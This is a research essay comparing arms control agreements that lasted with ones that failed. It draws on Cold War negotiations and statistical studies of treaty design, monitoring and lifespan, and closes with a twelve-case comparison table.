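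Coe and Vaynman compare pairs of Cold War negotiations. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed between 1980 and 1983, when the United States demanded inspections of any missile site at any time. American officials then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. In the second round they proposed permanent monitoring at one plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others, and the two sides reached agreement in 1987.

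These pairs are good evidence because they include failures and much stayed the same within each pair. But by 1987 other things had changed besides the inspection rules. Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow, and the Soviet leadership had decided that the army's secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. It is hard to say whether the trade-off had become milder or the leaders had come to want a deal and worried less about the trade-off. The theory would be easier to test if someone had rated the severity of the trade-off before the outcome of each negotiation was known.

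### Four proposals that failed

The trade-off was a serious obstacle to some well-known proposals and hardly mattered for others.

| Proposal | How far it got | Could other states have checked it without inspectors? |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A vote in a UN commission | No |
| Hague air warfare rules, 1923 | A complete text by lawyers from six countries | Mostly, since a bombed city is easy to see |
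| Standstill on hydrogen bomb tests, 1952 | Discussion inside the American government | Yes, for large explosions |
| Limits on multiple-warhead missiles, 1970 | Rival American and Soviet offers | Flight tests yes, deployed missiles no |

The Baruch Plan began as a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the US State Department in March 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants thought inspections alone were not enough. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants across several countries so that no country would gain too much if the system broke down.

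Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June, made it tougher by adding swift punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until a late stage. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied within days with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would destroy all nuclear weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended its chances of adoption.

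The trade-off was plainly part of the problem. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the game began. Some American generals then favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and a survey could have given them a list of targets.

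But the plan would probably have failed even if inspectors could have kept every secret. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. By mid-1946 each government was negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. The most famous rejected proposal is therefore a poor test of any single explanation, including the trade-off.

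The Hague rules on air warfare failed although other countries could have seen most violations. The Washington conference that limited battleships also asked a commission of lawyers to consider new methods of warfare, and the commission finished the rules in February 1923. They would have banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military targets such as troops, depots and arms factories. If a crew could not hit such a target without bombing the surrounding population indiscriminately, it would have had to leave the target alone.

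No government ratified the rules. Air staffs did not want to give up attacks on enemy cities before anyone knew what such attacks could achieve, and people disagreed about what counted as a military target. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany told President Roosevelt they would not bomb civilians, but those assurances broke down within the first year of the war. Many of the ideas in the rules later reappeared in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which is in force. A researcher could therefore record the rules as a failure or as the first draft of something governments adopted 54 years later.

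In 1952, when the United States was about to test its first hydrogen bomb, Vannevar Bush suggested postponing the test and offering the Soviet Union an agreement that neither country would test such a weapon. Bush had directed American military research during the Second World War and was a member of a State Department panel on disarmament, which Oppenheimer chaired. He later called the agreement "self-policing", since an explosion of that size could be detected from abroad. He also thought it wrong to hold the test three days before a presidential election and leave the winner to deal with the results.

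The defence secretary, Robert Lovett, wanted the idea dropped at once, and the test went ahead on 1 November with a yield of about ten megatons. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this was a promising deal because it needed no inspectors. It failed because American leaders didn't want to make the offer. They were ahead and feared that the Soviet Union would use a delay to catch up. Nobody knows how Stalin would have responded. The two sides might also have argued over whether the bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 counted under the terms, since it got some of its energy from fusion but was far smaller than the American one. Some researchers would leave this proposal off a list of failures because the Soviet Union never heard of it.

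The last of the four concerned missiles that carry several warheads and can aim each at a different target. The United States first tested one in 1968, the year before it began arms talks with the Soviet Union. In April 1970 the Americans offered to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered a ban on production and deployment that allowed tests and required no inspections. Each side rejected the other's version, and in June the United States began to deploy the missiles. The Soviet Union first tested its own in 1973.

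A ban would have been hard to verify because satellites can count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. Yet each country could observe the other's flight tests, and neither would have relied on a complicated weapon it had never tested, so a ban on tests alone might have been enough. The larger obstacle was that the United States had nearly finished testing and the Soviet Union had not started. A test ban would have preserved the American lead, while a ban that still allowed testing would have let the Soviet Union catch up. The Americans may even have demanded inspections because they expected Moscow to refuse.

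The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. Downs and colleagues point out that its 1979 successor would have let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40% by 1985. START II would have banned such missiles, but it never took effect. A history of adopted agreements would therefore include the limit on launchers but omit the more important limit on warheads, which negotiators also discussed.

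In 1946, 1952 and 1970, the United States was ahead in the technology concerned. It wanted either terms that kept its lead or no deal at all, and the Soviet Union had reason to reject any terms that left it behind. These positions explain the three cases at least as well as the trade-off does. The two explanations often lead to the same argument, because a country that is behind usually has more to hide.

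### Restraint without an agreement

A failed proposal does not always lead to the thing it was meant to prevent. Radiological weapons, the "death dust" on Maas's list, scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The US Army tested them in Utah from 1949 to 1952, the Soviet Union also worked on them, and Iraq tested prototypes in 1987. All three gave them up, and no state is known to have used one in war. The material was hard to produce, dangerous to handle and quick to decay, and nuclear and chemical weapons seemed more useful.

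In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty banning radiological weapons. Other governments at the disarmament talks in Geneva thought a ban on weapons nobody had was worth little. Sweden and others wanted it to also cover attacks on nuclear power stations, which could spread far more radiation. The talks continued until the early 1990s without producing a treaty.

Radiological weapons count as a failure on a list of proposals, because the treaty on them never took effect, but they count as a restraint that has held for decades on a list of technologies. If the treaty had taken effect in 1980, it would now be 46 years old with almost no violations, and researchers would be studying its text to explain its success.

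### Do states mostly sign what costs them little?

Downs and colleagues suspect that many real treaties resemble this imaginary one. They were responding to scholars who had found that states usually obey treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare these scholars to a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She has not noticed that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals now plays easier music.

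Governments also choose what they attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without cooperation. A promise to cut tariffs by 5% will hold if each side would answer a violation with two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts make violations more tempting, so they need longer punishments. Even if any violation ended cooperation for good, the deepest cut that could last would be about 37%.

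Their examples of shallow treaties include the missile freeze of 1972, which covered launchers of a kind the United States was not building at the time. They also cite studies of the Montreal Protocol, one of the surviving restraints that Scher and colleagues use as precedents for an AI treaty. Most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before the protocol was ratified. But its members later tightened the limits into a nearly complete phase-out, so a treaty that requires little at first can become much more demanding.

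Downs and colleagues admit that three treaties look like exceptions. The agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and long-range nuclear weapons (START) all required large cuts and had little formal enforcement. They doubt that these treaties count as deep, because the Soviet Union was changing so much that its old plans were no longer a fair guide to what it would have built. Their doubt is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to refute. Any deep treaty that worked without enforcement could be reclassified as shallow by revising the guess about what would have happened without it.

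Coe and Vaynman's model cannot show how common shallow treaties are, because they assume that B would arm without a deal. They leave out the case in which it would not because they consider it uninteresting, but that case may be the most important for anyone studying restraints that lasted.

### Do treaties constrain or screen?

The best-known attempt to measure this comes from economics. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, a member country can promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. The political scientist Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that members that had made this promise were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than similar members that had not. This suggested the promise constrained them.

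von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and came to a different view. Governments that signed had begun to change about four years earlier. Over that period, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. In the years just before signing, they behaved much like countries that had already signed. The Fund also encouraged members to make the promise once they had removed most of their restrictions. Signing therefore seemed to screen countries, by picking out those that already intended to behave well.

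von Stein compares the problem to testing a drug by letting sick and healthy people choose whether to take it. Statistical controls help, but nobody can directly measure a government's commitment to open markets. So von Stein built a model with one equation for the decision to sign and others for later behaviour, and allowed the unmeasured influences on them to be related. They were strongly related among the signatories. The estimated effect of signing fell to about 13 points for a country in its second year without restrictions, and it was close to zero for countries that had gone longer without them.

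In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue that a treaty can both attract governments that already mean to comply and constrain them afterwards. A government that means to comply is more likely to sign, and once it has signed, it risks its reputation if it breaks the promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient. If a government improves its behaviour beforehand because it expects to sign, that is also an effect of the treaty. They also show that most of the drop from 27 points to 13 came from other changes in the statistics, such as how von Stein allowed for the passage of time.

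They then tried matching, pairing signatories with countries that had looked nearly the same for four years but did not sign. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 points less likely to have restrictions. The margin of error runs from 4 to 43 points, which is compatible with both the original estimate and von Stein's. Only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories had good matches, and the ones left out tended to be those that had been most likely to sign. The result therefore applies mainly to governments that were less certain to join, which are arguably the ones a new treaty most needs to influence. Matching also can't rule out differences that nobody measured.

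Signing probably made some difference, but less than a simple comparison of members with non-members suggests. Signing an arms agreement could have a smaller effect, because most arms treaties allow withdrawal, whereas members cannot leave Article VIII. It could also have a larger effect, because a government may be willing to give up a weapon only if its rival does too. The agreement then matters a great deal even though both governments wanted it.

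If treaties mostly attract states already inclined to comply, a lasting treaty's record is chiefly evidence about its members. The treaty's terms explain part of that record if they also constrain what members do. Checking when members changed their behaviour can help distinguish these effects. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before it signed the convention against them, so the convention can't have caused that decision.

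The timing is sometimes harder to interpret. All five main nuclear powers had stopped testing before they signed the comprehensive test ban in September 1996, which is consistent with screening. But France and China carried out their last series of tests during the negotiations, probably because they expected the treaty to stop them from testing later. If so, a treaty that has never taken effect helped bring about two of the longest pauses in nuclear testing.

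## What have statistical comparisons of lasting and failed agreements found?

A single treaty's success or failure usually has several possible explanations. Comparing many treaties might show which explanations hold in general, but few researchers have tried this with arms control. Kuhn (2022) wrote that little is known about what makes arms control institutions resilient. The studies that set out to include failures cover either a few dozen agreements or thousands that are mostly unrelated to weapons.

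The clearest pattern in these studies is that numerical limits on the forces of rival great powers have a poor record. None of the studies shows that monitoring or outside supervision makes agreements last, although such an effect would be hard for them to detect. They also leave out nearly all the restraints that never took effect.

### Twenty-two European agreements

*Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) includes a study, first published in 2024, of 22 legally binding agreements between rivals, from the peace treaties after the First World War to the 2015 Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. Some, such as the naval treaties and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, limited weapons. Others kept forces out of a particular place, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic or the buffer zone in Cyprus.

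Lippert used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for samples too small for ordinary statistics. It treats each case as a combination of conditions and looks for combinations that nearly always come with the same outcome. Lippert chose four conditions:

- The parties included rival great powers.
- The agreement set national limits, meaning numerical caps on a country's forces as a whole.
- It demilitarised a particular area.
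- It delegated work such as monitoring to an outside body.

Each agreement gets a score on each condition, from 0 if the condition is absent to 1 if it is fully present, and another score for success. Lippert based the success score on how long the agreement lasted, whether the parties were still carrying it out, and whether they went to war and why. Thirteen agreements scored 1 for success, and four scored 0, including the London naval treaties and the Minsk agreements. The other five scored in between, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe at 0.4 and the missile treaty at 0.6.

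The researcher then groups agreements that have the same combination of conditions and simplifies the combinations. For example, the 1954 agreement that created an arms control agency for western European countries had delegation but none of the other three conditions, and it succeeded. Agreements on Cyprus, Northern Ireland and the Transdniestria region of Moldova also succeeded, and differed only in demilitarising an area. Demilitarisation seems to have made no difference here, so the researcher drops it. This leaves delegation, no national limits and no great-power rivalry as one path to success.

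Lippert found two paths to failure. The first combines great-power rivalry and national limits with no delegation and no demilitarised area. Four agreements fit it: the London naval treaties, a 1935 naval treaty between Britain and Germany, the missile treaty and the conventional forces treaty. Their failure scores (one minus success) are 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.6, so the path's consistency, or how reliably it leads to failure, is 3 / 4 = 0.75. The second path fits two agreements between Finland and Soviet Russia.

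Lippert concludes from the four-agreement path that rivalry predicts failure when combined with either national limits or a lack of delegation. But all four agreements had both features, so we can't tell from them which one mattered. Lippert's scores for all 15 agreements involving rival great powers are more informative.

| Agreements involving rival great powers | Number | Fully successful | Average success score |
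|---|---|---|---|
| With national limits | 8 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Without national limits | 7 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Little or no delegation | 10 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Substantial delegation | 5 | 3 | 0.68 |

Success rates differ greatly between agreements with and without national limits, while delegation makes little difference. The two successes with national limits were the settlements that restricted the losers of the Second World War and, in 1990, a reuniting Germany. None of the five peacetime treaties that capped arms between great powers received the top score.

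Lippert suggests that such caps are fragile because they fix a balance of power that keeps changing, as it did when former Soviet allies joined NATO. A country that is losing ground has reason to leave even if everyone is complying. Countries can also put their money into weapons that the treaty does not cover.

Another explanation is that the agreements without national limits required less. A great power gives up much less by keeping guns off the Åland Islands than by capping its fleet. If so, Lippert's result partly reflects the pattern that Downs and colleagues described, in which undemanding agreements are the easiest to keep. The eight treaties with caps are also not independent cases, because three are naval agreements from the years before the Second World War, and the same worsening politics ended all three.

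Lippert expected delegation to lead to success when combined with either a demilitarised area or great-power rivalry, but neither combination appeared among the paths, so neither hypothesis was supported. A major obstacle was that the agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine had identical scores on all four conditions, although the first two succeeded and the third gave way to a full-scale war. Still, six of the eight agreements that combined substantial delegation with a demilitarised area were fully successful, compared with 13 of 22 overall, so the hypothesis about demilitarised areas is unproven rather than refuted.

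The success scores are the study's main weakness. The 1923 Lausanne agreements, which demilitarised the Turkish Straits, score 1, although a new convention replaced them in 1936 and let Turkey fortify the straits again. The Washington Naval Treaty lasted about as long and ended the same year, but it scores 0.4. The 2008 agreement on Georgia scores 1, although it is recent and its success may not last. Lippert acknowledges that some agreements may look successful only because they are new, and that the settlements after the Second World War succeeded mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control.

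Small changes in scoring can matter in a sample this size. If the missile treaty, which lasted 31 years, had scored 1 instead of 0.6, the consistency of the main path to failure would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.65, below what most researchers who use the method accept.

### A study of lifespans with no short lives

Budlong's (2021) master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, examined more directly which design features are associated with long-lived agreements. Budlong applied the same method to 29 agreements, mostly on nuclear weapons, and counted those that had lasted more than 24 years as long-lived. The four features were a body for settling disputes, verification provisions, at least one nuclear-armed member, and a mechanism for transferring technology.

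Most surprisingly, agreements without verification provisions tended to last longer. Seventeen of the 29 agreements had none, including two voluntary groups of nuclear exporters that had lasted more than 45 years. Budlong suggests that there may be an ideal level of verification, since too little gives members no confidence and too much creates disputes. Agreements with a body for handling disputes also tended to last longer.

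The sample can't support either finding. Only seven of the agreements counted as short-lived, and all seven had begun in 1997 or later, so none could have lasted more than 24 years by 2021. They were censored cases, and Budlong expected nearly all of them to become long-lived. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had both collapsed, but they counted as long-lived because they had lasted more than 24 years. SALT I, the five-year freeze on missile launchers, also counted as long-lived because Budlong treated an agreement as still in force if another had followed it.

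In effect, the thesis compares agreements from before 1997 with later ones. If verification was more common in the later ones, it would seem to shorten an agreement's life even if it had no effect. Budlong acknowledges that removing the seven young agreements would leave no variation to explain, and recommends a hazard model for future research.

Budlong also says that an agreement needs a nuclear-armed member to last long. But the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America had lasted more than fifty years without one, so a nuclear-armed member is not strictly necessary.

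### Treaties and executive agreements

A much larger study does use a hazard model. The United States can make a binding international agreement either as a treaty, which needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, or as an executive agreement, which the president usually makes under authority that Congress has already given. Some legal scholars had argued that executive agreements are just as reliable and easier to conclude, so the United States could do without treaties.

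Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* tested this on 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko treated an agreement as ended when it dropped off the State Department's annual list of agreements in force. Only 5% of the agreements were treaties. About 20% of all the agreements ended while under observation, and the rest were censored.

Nyarko used the Cox model, which medical researchers often use to compare how long patients survive under different treatments. In its simplest form, the hazard for agreement *i* at age *t* is

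$$h_i(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x_i}$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, and h<sub>0</sub>(t) is the hazard for an executive agreement of age t. The model assumes only that being a treaty multiplies the hazard by the same factor, e<sup>β</sup>, at every age. The hazard itself can rise or fall as agreements get older. Nyarko's fuller versions also controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president and the president's strength in the Senate.

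Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements in every version of the analysis. Nyarko's example of a typical agreement is a Reagan-era defence agreement with Mexico. The estimated chance of such an agreement ending within the period was about 14% if it was a treaty and 40% if it was an executive agreement. Nyarko also reports 0.15 and 0.5 as probabilities, but these appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over the whole period and can exceed one.

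Nyarko's explanation is that getting a treaty through the Senate is hard, so presidents try only when they are serious about a promise. If that is right, treaties should outlast executive agreements by the widest margin when the president has little support in the Senate. The estimates fit this prediction, but the difference is small. A treaty's hazard of ending was 27% of an executive agreement's when support was weak and 31% when it was stronger. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary because no president in the period could reach two thirds of the Senate without votes from the other party.

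If that explanation is right, treaties partly select for promises that were already more likely to last, as von Stein argued. Turning a half-hearted promise into a treaty would then prolong it much less than one would expect from the gap between 14% and 40%.

The sample also contains little arms control and no secret agreements. Treaties make up 94% of the extradition agreements but only 1% of the defence agreements, so the result comes mostly from subjects such as crime and taxation. The study counts an agreement as ended whether a government abandoned it or it reached its planned expiry, as START I did in 2009. Some of the executive agreements may have been short because they had served their purpose.

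### Do treaties achieve what they are for?

An agreement can last for decades without achieving its aims. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first review to combine the statistical research on whether treaties work. One of them told Nautilus that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine, and they covered 53 treaties.

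*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime matters had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature linked to better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not.

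The title overstates what the evidence can show about arms control. The review covered only treaties with more than two parties, which excludes all agreements between Washington and Moscow alone. Poirier and Hoffman also accept that some treaties may seem ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. The reviewers combined outcomes as different as child labour and migration by converting each result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty. A small effect in a large study can get the same score as a large effect in a small one.

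The finding on enforcement fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that demanding agreements need credible punishment for violations. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change how governments behave. But governments that sign may have been about to change anyway, as von Stein found with the International Monetary Fund's rules on payments.

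### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

That problem is especially serious for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since a country that doesn't want nuclear weapons loses little by promising not to build them. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 earlier statistical studies of the treaty's effect. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

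In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for countries' reasons for joining. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then used matching, as Simmons and Hopkins had, to compare members with similar non-members. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member.

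The comparison works only if countries that looked alike in the data wanted the bomb equally. As CSIS points out, a government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it, so researchers can't fully measure that desire, which is the most important factor. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden influence would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Their result is decent evidence that the treaty restrained some of its members, though the true effect could be much smaller than sixfold.

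This doesn't contradict Hoffman's review, because one security treaty can work well even if the average effect across its group is too small to detect. But Fuhrmann and Lupu studied whether countries obeyed a treaty that has survived. Their estimate would be equally interesting if the treaty had collapsed in 1995, and it does not explain why the treaty lasted.

### Why monitoring may look useless

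Hoffman's review found no benefit from oversight or transparency, Budlong found that agreements without verification lasted longer, and Lippert's sample showed that delegation made little difference to agreements between great powers. A newer book suggests why such comparisons may mislead readers about whether monitoring helps.

In *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026), Vaynman examines when adversaries agree to limit their arms and how much monitoring they choose. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, using a definition broad enough to include the Treaty of Versailles. By this count, they are only somewhat more common than wars between states.

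Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside a country can make an agreement more likely, because it leaves the country's rivals less sure what to expect. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat will probably not bother with an agreement. If a new leader takes power in the rival country and that estimate falls to 60%, an agreement may be worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. A government that is 90% sure its rival would behave can rely on an informal understanding. If unrest in the rival country makes it less confident, it may want a written agreement, but light monitoring will be enough.

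The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is Vaynman's leading example of the riskier kind. In 1987 American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate, and the treaty included extensive inspections. Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, an earlier version of the argument, tested it on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest both made an agreement more likely, after allowing for other influences.

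Neither test measures how long agreements last, but the theory implies that studies that do could underrate monitoring. If countries use heavy monitoring mainly when they expect cheating, heavily monitored agreements will tend to be those already at the greatest risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreements between distrustful rivals survive 30% of the time without monitoring and 50% with it, and that all such rivals choose monitoring. More trusting rivals do without it, and 80% of their agreements survive. A researcher who compared the survival rates of monitored and unmonitored agreements might conclude that monitoring is harmful, even though it saves one in five agreements between distrustful rivals.

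Doctors' records have the same problem, since the strongest drugs go to the sickest patients. Comparing agreements between rivals who distrusted each other equally would address it. Lippert crudely attempts this by including a condition for great-power rivalry, but the five agreements with both rivalry and substantial delegation are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Which proposals are missing?

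These studies include failures of different kinds, but none follows a set of proposals from first draft to survival or collapse.

| Study | What counts against an agreement | Restraints that never took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lippert | A low score for duration, implementation or peace | Left out |
| Budlong | Having lasted 24 years or less | 19 dropped from an original list of 48 |
| Nyarko | Disappearing from the official list | Left out |
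| Poirier and Hoffman | No measurable effect in the intended direction | Only treaties whose effects someone has measured |
| Fuhrmann and Lupu | Members seeking or acquiring nuclear weapons | Not relevant, since they study one treaty |
| Vaynman | Not measured, since the question is when agreements form | Periods without an agreement count, whether or not anyone proposed one |

Vaynman's comparison comes closest to covering the stage before adoption. But if two rivals signed nothing in a given year, a serious proposal may have failed, or nobody may have made one. A proposal that failed over inspections is useful evidence about them, unlike a year without proposals.

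Budlong began with a better list for this purpose, Kreps's dataset of 48 proposed agreements, 29 of which took effect. Kreps had used it to study how an agreement's legal design affects whether it enters into force. Budlong studied what happens afterwards, and dropped the 19 agreements that never took effect because they had no lifespan to measure. That is reasonable for a study of lifespans, but it removes 40% of the proposals.

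Entry into force is also an imperfect test of whether a restraint existed. The United States never ratified SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, so a study like Budlong's would exclude it. Yet Presidents Carter and Reagan both agreed not to exceed the treaty's limits.

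## Which features separate survivors from failures?

Statistical studies have not settled which features make a restraint last, so this section compares six well-documented survivors with six well-documented collapses. A sample this small can cast doubt on some popular explanations but can't establish new ones.

Two features differ sharply between the groups. Five of the six collapsed restraints set numerical limits on rivals' weapons, and none of the survivors did. Members could also expect a large military gain from leaving five of the collapsed restraints but only one of the survivors. Inspections, binding terms and legal alternatives to the banned activity were about equally common in both groups.

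### Four more survivors

The six survivors are the 1963 test ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the agreements on Antarctica, outer space, the spread of nuclear weapons and blinding lasers.

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and it took effect in 1961. *The Antarctic Treaty* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1961) bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions south of 60°S. Armed forces may still support scientific work there, and the treaty does not affect rights on the high seas. Seven of the signatories had claimed parts of the continent. The treaty neither recognises nor cancels those claims and forbids new ones, so no signatory had to give up its claim.

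Members that do substantial research in Antarctica may inspect any station there at any time. The treaty is also unusually hard to leave, because a member can withdraw only through a disagreement over an amendment. The most direct route starts with a review conference, which no member could demand for the first thirty years. If an amendment approved there has not taken effect after two years, any member may withdraw with two years' notice.

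The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its members to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. It does not forbid spy satellites, conventional weapons in orbit or long-range missiles that pass through space. The American government said that a missile that entered orbit but came down on its target before completing a circuit would not break the treaty, and the Soviet Union later deployed one. Members may visit each other's installations on the Moon, but they have no right to inspect satellites. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

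The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and all but four states take part in it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its original term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and left in 2003, although Finke notes that many other members don't recognise its departure.

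The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is under strain. Its 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed over a single regional issue, according to Goodman (2026) in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology in *The fault lines that persist six months on*.

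The protocol on blinding laser weapons dates from 1995 and took effect in 1998. It bans using lasers designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone else. As Scher and colleagues point out, it does not ban testing them. Armies may also use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or damage sensors, even if this accidentally blinds someone.

### Twelve restraints side by side

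The first five columns of the table describe each restraint as it began. Coding them later would let the outcome affect the coding, because the parties to a treaty that lasts have more time to drop an awkward term, as happened with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The last two columns describe circumstances that can change, so they cover the whole time the restraint was in force.

A restraint has a "legal alternative" if its members could lawfully pursue much of the same aim in another way. "Large gain from leaving" means a complying member could have expected a big military advantage from doing what the restraint forbade. "Outsiders gaining" means a country outside the restraint was building up the capability the restraint covered.

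| Restraint | On-site inspections | Legally binding | Fixed end date | Legal alternative | Numerical limits on rivals | Large gain from leaving | Outsiders gaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 1963 test ban | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
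| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Blinding laser protocol | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Survivors with the feature** | **2** | **6** | **1** | **6** | **0** | **1** | **2** |
| 1958–61 test moratorium | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Naval limits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
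| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conventional forces treaty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New START | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Collapses with the feature** | **3** | **5** | **3** | **5** | **5** | **5** | **4** |

### Features common to both groups

On-site inspections were slightly more common among agreements that collapsed than among those that survived. New START is the clearest example of inspections failing to keep an agreement alive. *The Irreversibility Paradox*, a comparison of six arms agreements, counts more than 300 inspections under the treaty, which still expired. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the checks in the conventional forces treaty as similar to those in nuclear agreements, and that treaty also ended.

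The 1963 test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention have each lasted more than half a century without inspectors. Members of the convention are supposed to report on their biological defence work, but only 98 of 185 did so in 2022, the best year up to then, according to *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023).

The two survivors with inspections had an advantage over the arms treaties, because their inspectors visit places that hold few military secrets. Nobody kept important weapons in Antarctica. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors mostly visit civilian nuclear plants, and the five recognised nuclear powers don't have to open their weapons sites. The transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe was therefore mild in both cases.

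All six survivors are legally binding, but so were five of the collapses. The table also makes a legally binding agreement look more necessary than it is, because people who list survivors usually start from treaties. The nuclear testing pauses that began in the 1990s have lasted without a binding test ban in force. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents made parallel promises to withdraw many of their shorter-range nuclear weapons. Neither signed anything or accepted inspections, but the two countries largely kept these promises for decades. By 2023, however, the United States judged Russia's forces inconsistent with them.

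Every restraint that survived left its members a legal alternative, but so did five of the six that collapsed. This feature would look important to anyone who studied only the survivors. Among those that collapsed, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The conventional forces treaty applied only west of the Ural mountains, so the Soviet Union could keep tanks further east. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20.

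Only the test moratorium left no permitted alternative to what it banned. That fits the view that the 1963 treaty lasted because it allowed underground tests, but one case is not enough to show that an alternative usually helps. An alternative can even do harm. Russia used the INF Treaty's exemption for missiles meant for ships and aircraft as cover when it tested the missile that helped end that treaty.

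Fixed end dates were more common among the collapses than among the survivors, by three to one. The end date plainly mattered for New START, which had no second extension. Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty outlived its original term, and three treaties with no end date collapsed. An end date may only show whether the members still want the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members still wanted it in 1995, while the United States wanted a different agreement from New START in 2026.

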